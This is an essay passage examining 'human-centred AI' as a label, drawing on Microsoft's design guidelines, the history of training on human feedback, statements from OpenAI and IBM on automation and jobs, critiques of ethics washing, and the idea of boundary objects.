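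Human-centred AI has had more influence on design practice than on formal problems. Syracuse University's iSchool, for example, recommends Microsoft's 18 guidelines on human-AI interaction to product teams deciding questions such as how a system should behave when it makes a mistake. Before publishing the guidelines in 2019, Microsoft's researchers asked 49 design practitioners to check them against 20 popular products and look for examples where a product followed or broke each one. This tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether products that follow them are better for their users.

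Evaluation is less advanced for language models. Van der Maden and Zhu argue in *Blind Spot in Human-centered AI Evaluation* that researchers often call for better criteria but lack methods for developing them from actual users' experiences and needs. For example, a hospital testing a program that summarises medical notes can easily count the facts in a summary. It is harder to find out which missing fact would cause a tired doctor to make a mistake, and the answer may differ between an emergency department and a diabetes clinic.

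Universities in Budapest, Dublin, Naples and Utrecht also used EU money to design a master's programme in human-centred AI that combines technical subjects with ethics and law. Graduates may choose different problems because of it, even after the term goes out of fashion. It is unclear how much of the teaching is new, since a department can put together a degree largely from modules it already offers.

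### Human feedback as a rival explanation

Since 2022 the companies that make chatbots have collected human judgements on a very large scale. Wang and colleagues observe that definitions of human-centred AI vary a great deal but its evaluation methods are fairly consistent, and that for language models these methods mostly consist of asking individual users for feedback. Training on human feedback seems to fit that description, so it could be counted as a success for human-centred AI.

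Training AI on human judgements spread for reasons that had little to do with the label. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a simulated figure to do a backflip. Nobody could write a formula for a good backflip, but a person could watch two short clips and choose the better one. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. The technique solved a technical problem and would have been useful even to a company with no interest in people's welfare.

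The commercial reason for training on human feedback became clear in 2022, when OpenAI compared two language models. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that had trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Any company that sold a chatbot would have wanted to make a small model more attractive to users in this way.

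One way to separate the two explanations is to look at what developers did when they could get a similar signal without asking people. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a language model, guided by a written list of principles, replaced human raters in judging which answers were less harmful. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason largely with automatic checks on whether a mathematical answer was right or a program passed its tests. Both methods are cheaper and faster than paying raters. Developers who valued human participation for its own sake would have had a reason to resist the change, but few seem to have done so.

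But the history only partly supports the commercial explanation. Christiano and colleagues shared Russell's concern that AI systems might pursue badly specified goals, and they built on research into learning from human behaviour. Companies still use human judgements for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as tone. The concern behind human-compatible AI therefore probably helped produce the most widely used training method of the past few years, even though most of the companies that adopted it never used the term "human-compatible".

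### Company statements and company aims

A company can have guidelines for its product teams and quite different goals elsewhere. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines that intelligence by comparison with people, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI became more specific in "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, which set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI also said that, by its own measurements, it already had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities".

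The intern could count as augmentation, since a scientist who hands over several days of routine work can spend that time on something else. An automated researcher is harder to describe as augmentation, because its name refers to the scientist's own job. Someone at OpenAI could still decide what it should investigate. That might satisfy Shneiderman's demand for human control at the highest level, but it would not satisfy a definition that rules out replacing people. OpenAI has not broken its promise that everyone would benefit, and it can argue that automated research would lead to cures and cheaper goods for people who have never heard of it.

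IBM's commitment was narrower and is easier to compare with what followed. The first of its published principles is that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company expected to slow or pause hiring for jobs that AI could do. About 26,000 people worked in roles that did not involve customers, and he said he could easily see 30 per cent of those roles, or about 7,800 jobs, being replaced over five years. In 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred people in human resources, but that total employment at IBM had risen because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

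IBM could say that it had augmented its workforce as a whole, but the people whose work the software took over might disagree. The principle doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify whether the intelligence to be augmented is each employee's or the company's.

Companies also use the phrase to sell products. CXM's *Is Human-Centric AI Just Marketing Spin?* criticises a Precedence Research market forecast that refers repeatedly to "human-centric workflows" but offers little detail on how companies design them or measure their effects on people. One forecast discussed in the trade press is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows how easily a seller can treat the label as a product feature without giving buyers any way to measure it.

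### Ethics washing, and the case for a loose word

Ryan argues that human-centred AI lets corporations support something that looks ethical and progressive but requires very little of them. He calls it a form of ethics washing, or "human-washing". Ethics washing means using ethical language to gain approval or avoid regulation without changing practice, so the charge requires evidence about the language, the motive and the practice.

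Evidence about practice is harder to find than evidence about language, but there is some. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, whose job was to help product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it was increasing its overall investment in the subject. But the people it laid off had connected principles with the building of products, and that work was missing elsewhere, according to the Finnish interviews.

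Motive is the hardest part to establish. Microsoft made these cuts while laying off 10,000 people, so they are weak evidence of why it adopted the principles. In the Finnish companies, practice may have stayed the same because clients wrote the requirements, not because anyone was trying to mislead the public. Such a company's human-centred work is ineffective, but "washing" seems the wrong word for it. Publicity may embarrass a company that is pretending, but one that never meets its users needs a contract that lets it do so.

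Another criticism applies whatever the motive. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) argues that talk of empowering users usually assumes they have already given up the choice of whether to join a future full of AI. Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant, trains them well and asks for their suggestions, but does not allow anyone to work without it. Even if the employer sincerely wants to empower them and the assistant is excellent, the staff have gained some abilities but lost the power to refuse. A survey about how helpful they find the assistant would not measure that loss.

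Defenders of the labels can accept much of this and still argue that a loose term is useful because it brings people together. In *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Baeza-Yates, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) note that research communities may use different terms for similar topics. They organised a meeting at a large conference so that people from universities and industry could compare their work. Their observation partly supports the renaming claim, since it implies that the topics are much the same. It also supports using a shared name, because a psychologist studying trust in automation may miss an engineer's paper on the same problem if they use different terms.

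The list of six challenges by Ozmen Garibay's group is an example of what researchers can achieve under such a name. According to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper* (2023), Shneiderman began the process, Ozmen Garibay and Winslow led it, and the organisers held open sessions at two annual conferences as well as a workshop. The 26 experts probably would not have agreed to meet if they had first had to settle on one definition. The drawback is that the list does not rank its goals.

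Cooperation has been limited. In 2023, Capel and Brereton still thought that researchers in AI and in human-computer interaction needed to work together more, and Tahaei and colleagues found that each of the four conferences concentrated on particular themes. Schmager and colleagues think a shared definition would reduce misunderstandings and let people align their goals. That view is compatible with using the term loosely if the two apply in different settings. A conference can use a loose name to attract people who disagree, while a company that advertises a human-centred product should have to say what that means.

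The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer studied a similar situation in 1989. In the early twentieth century, the zoologists at Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology depended on amateur collectors and trappers, who had different reasons for catching animals. All of them could use the same specimens and maps without agreeing on why these mattered. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", and many writers have cited the idea in defence of loose concepts. But the museum's director also insisted on strict methods, requiring collectors to preserve each animal in a particular way and record where and when they had caught it.

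Researchers in human-centred AI share a name, but Bevilacqua and colleagues found that they have few standard methods in common. In the *Overcooked* kitchen, by contrast, a computer scientist can test a training algorithm and a psychologist can study how people anticipate a partner. Each can use the other's results even if they disagree about what "human-centred" means.
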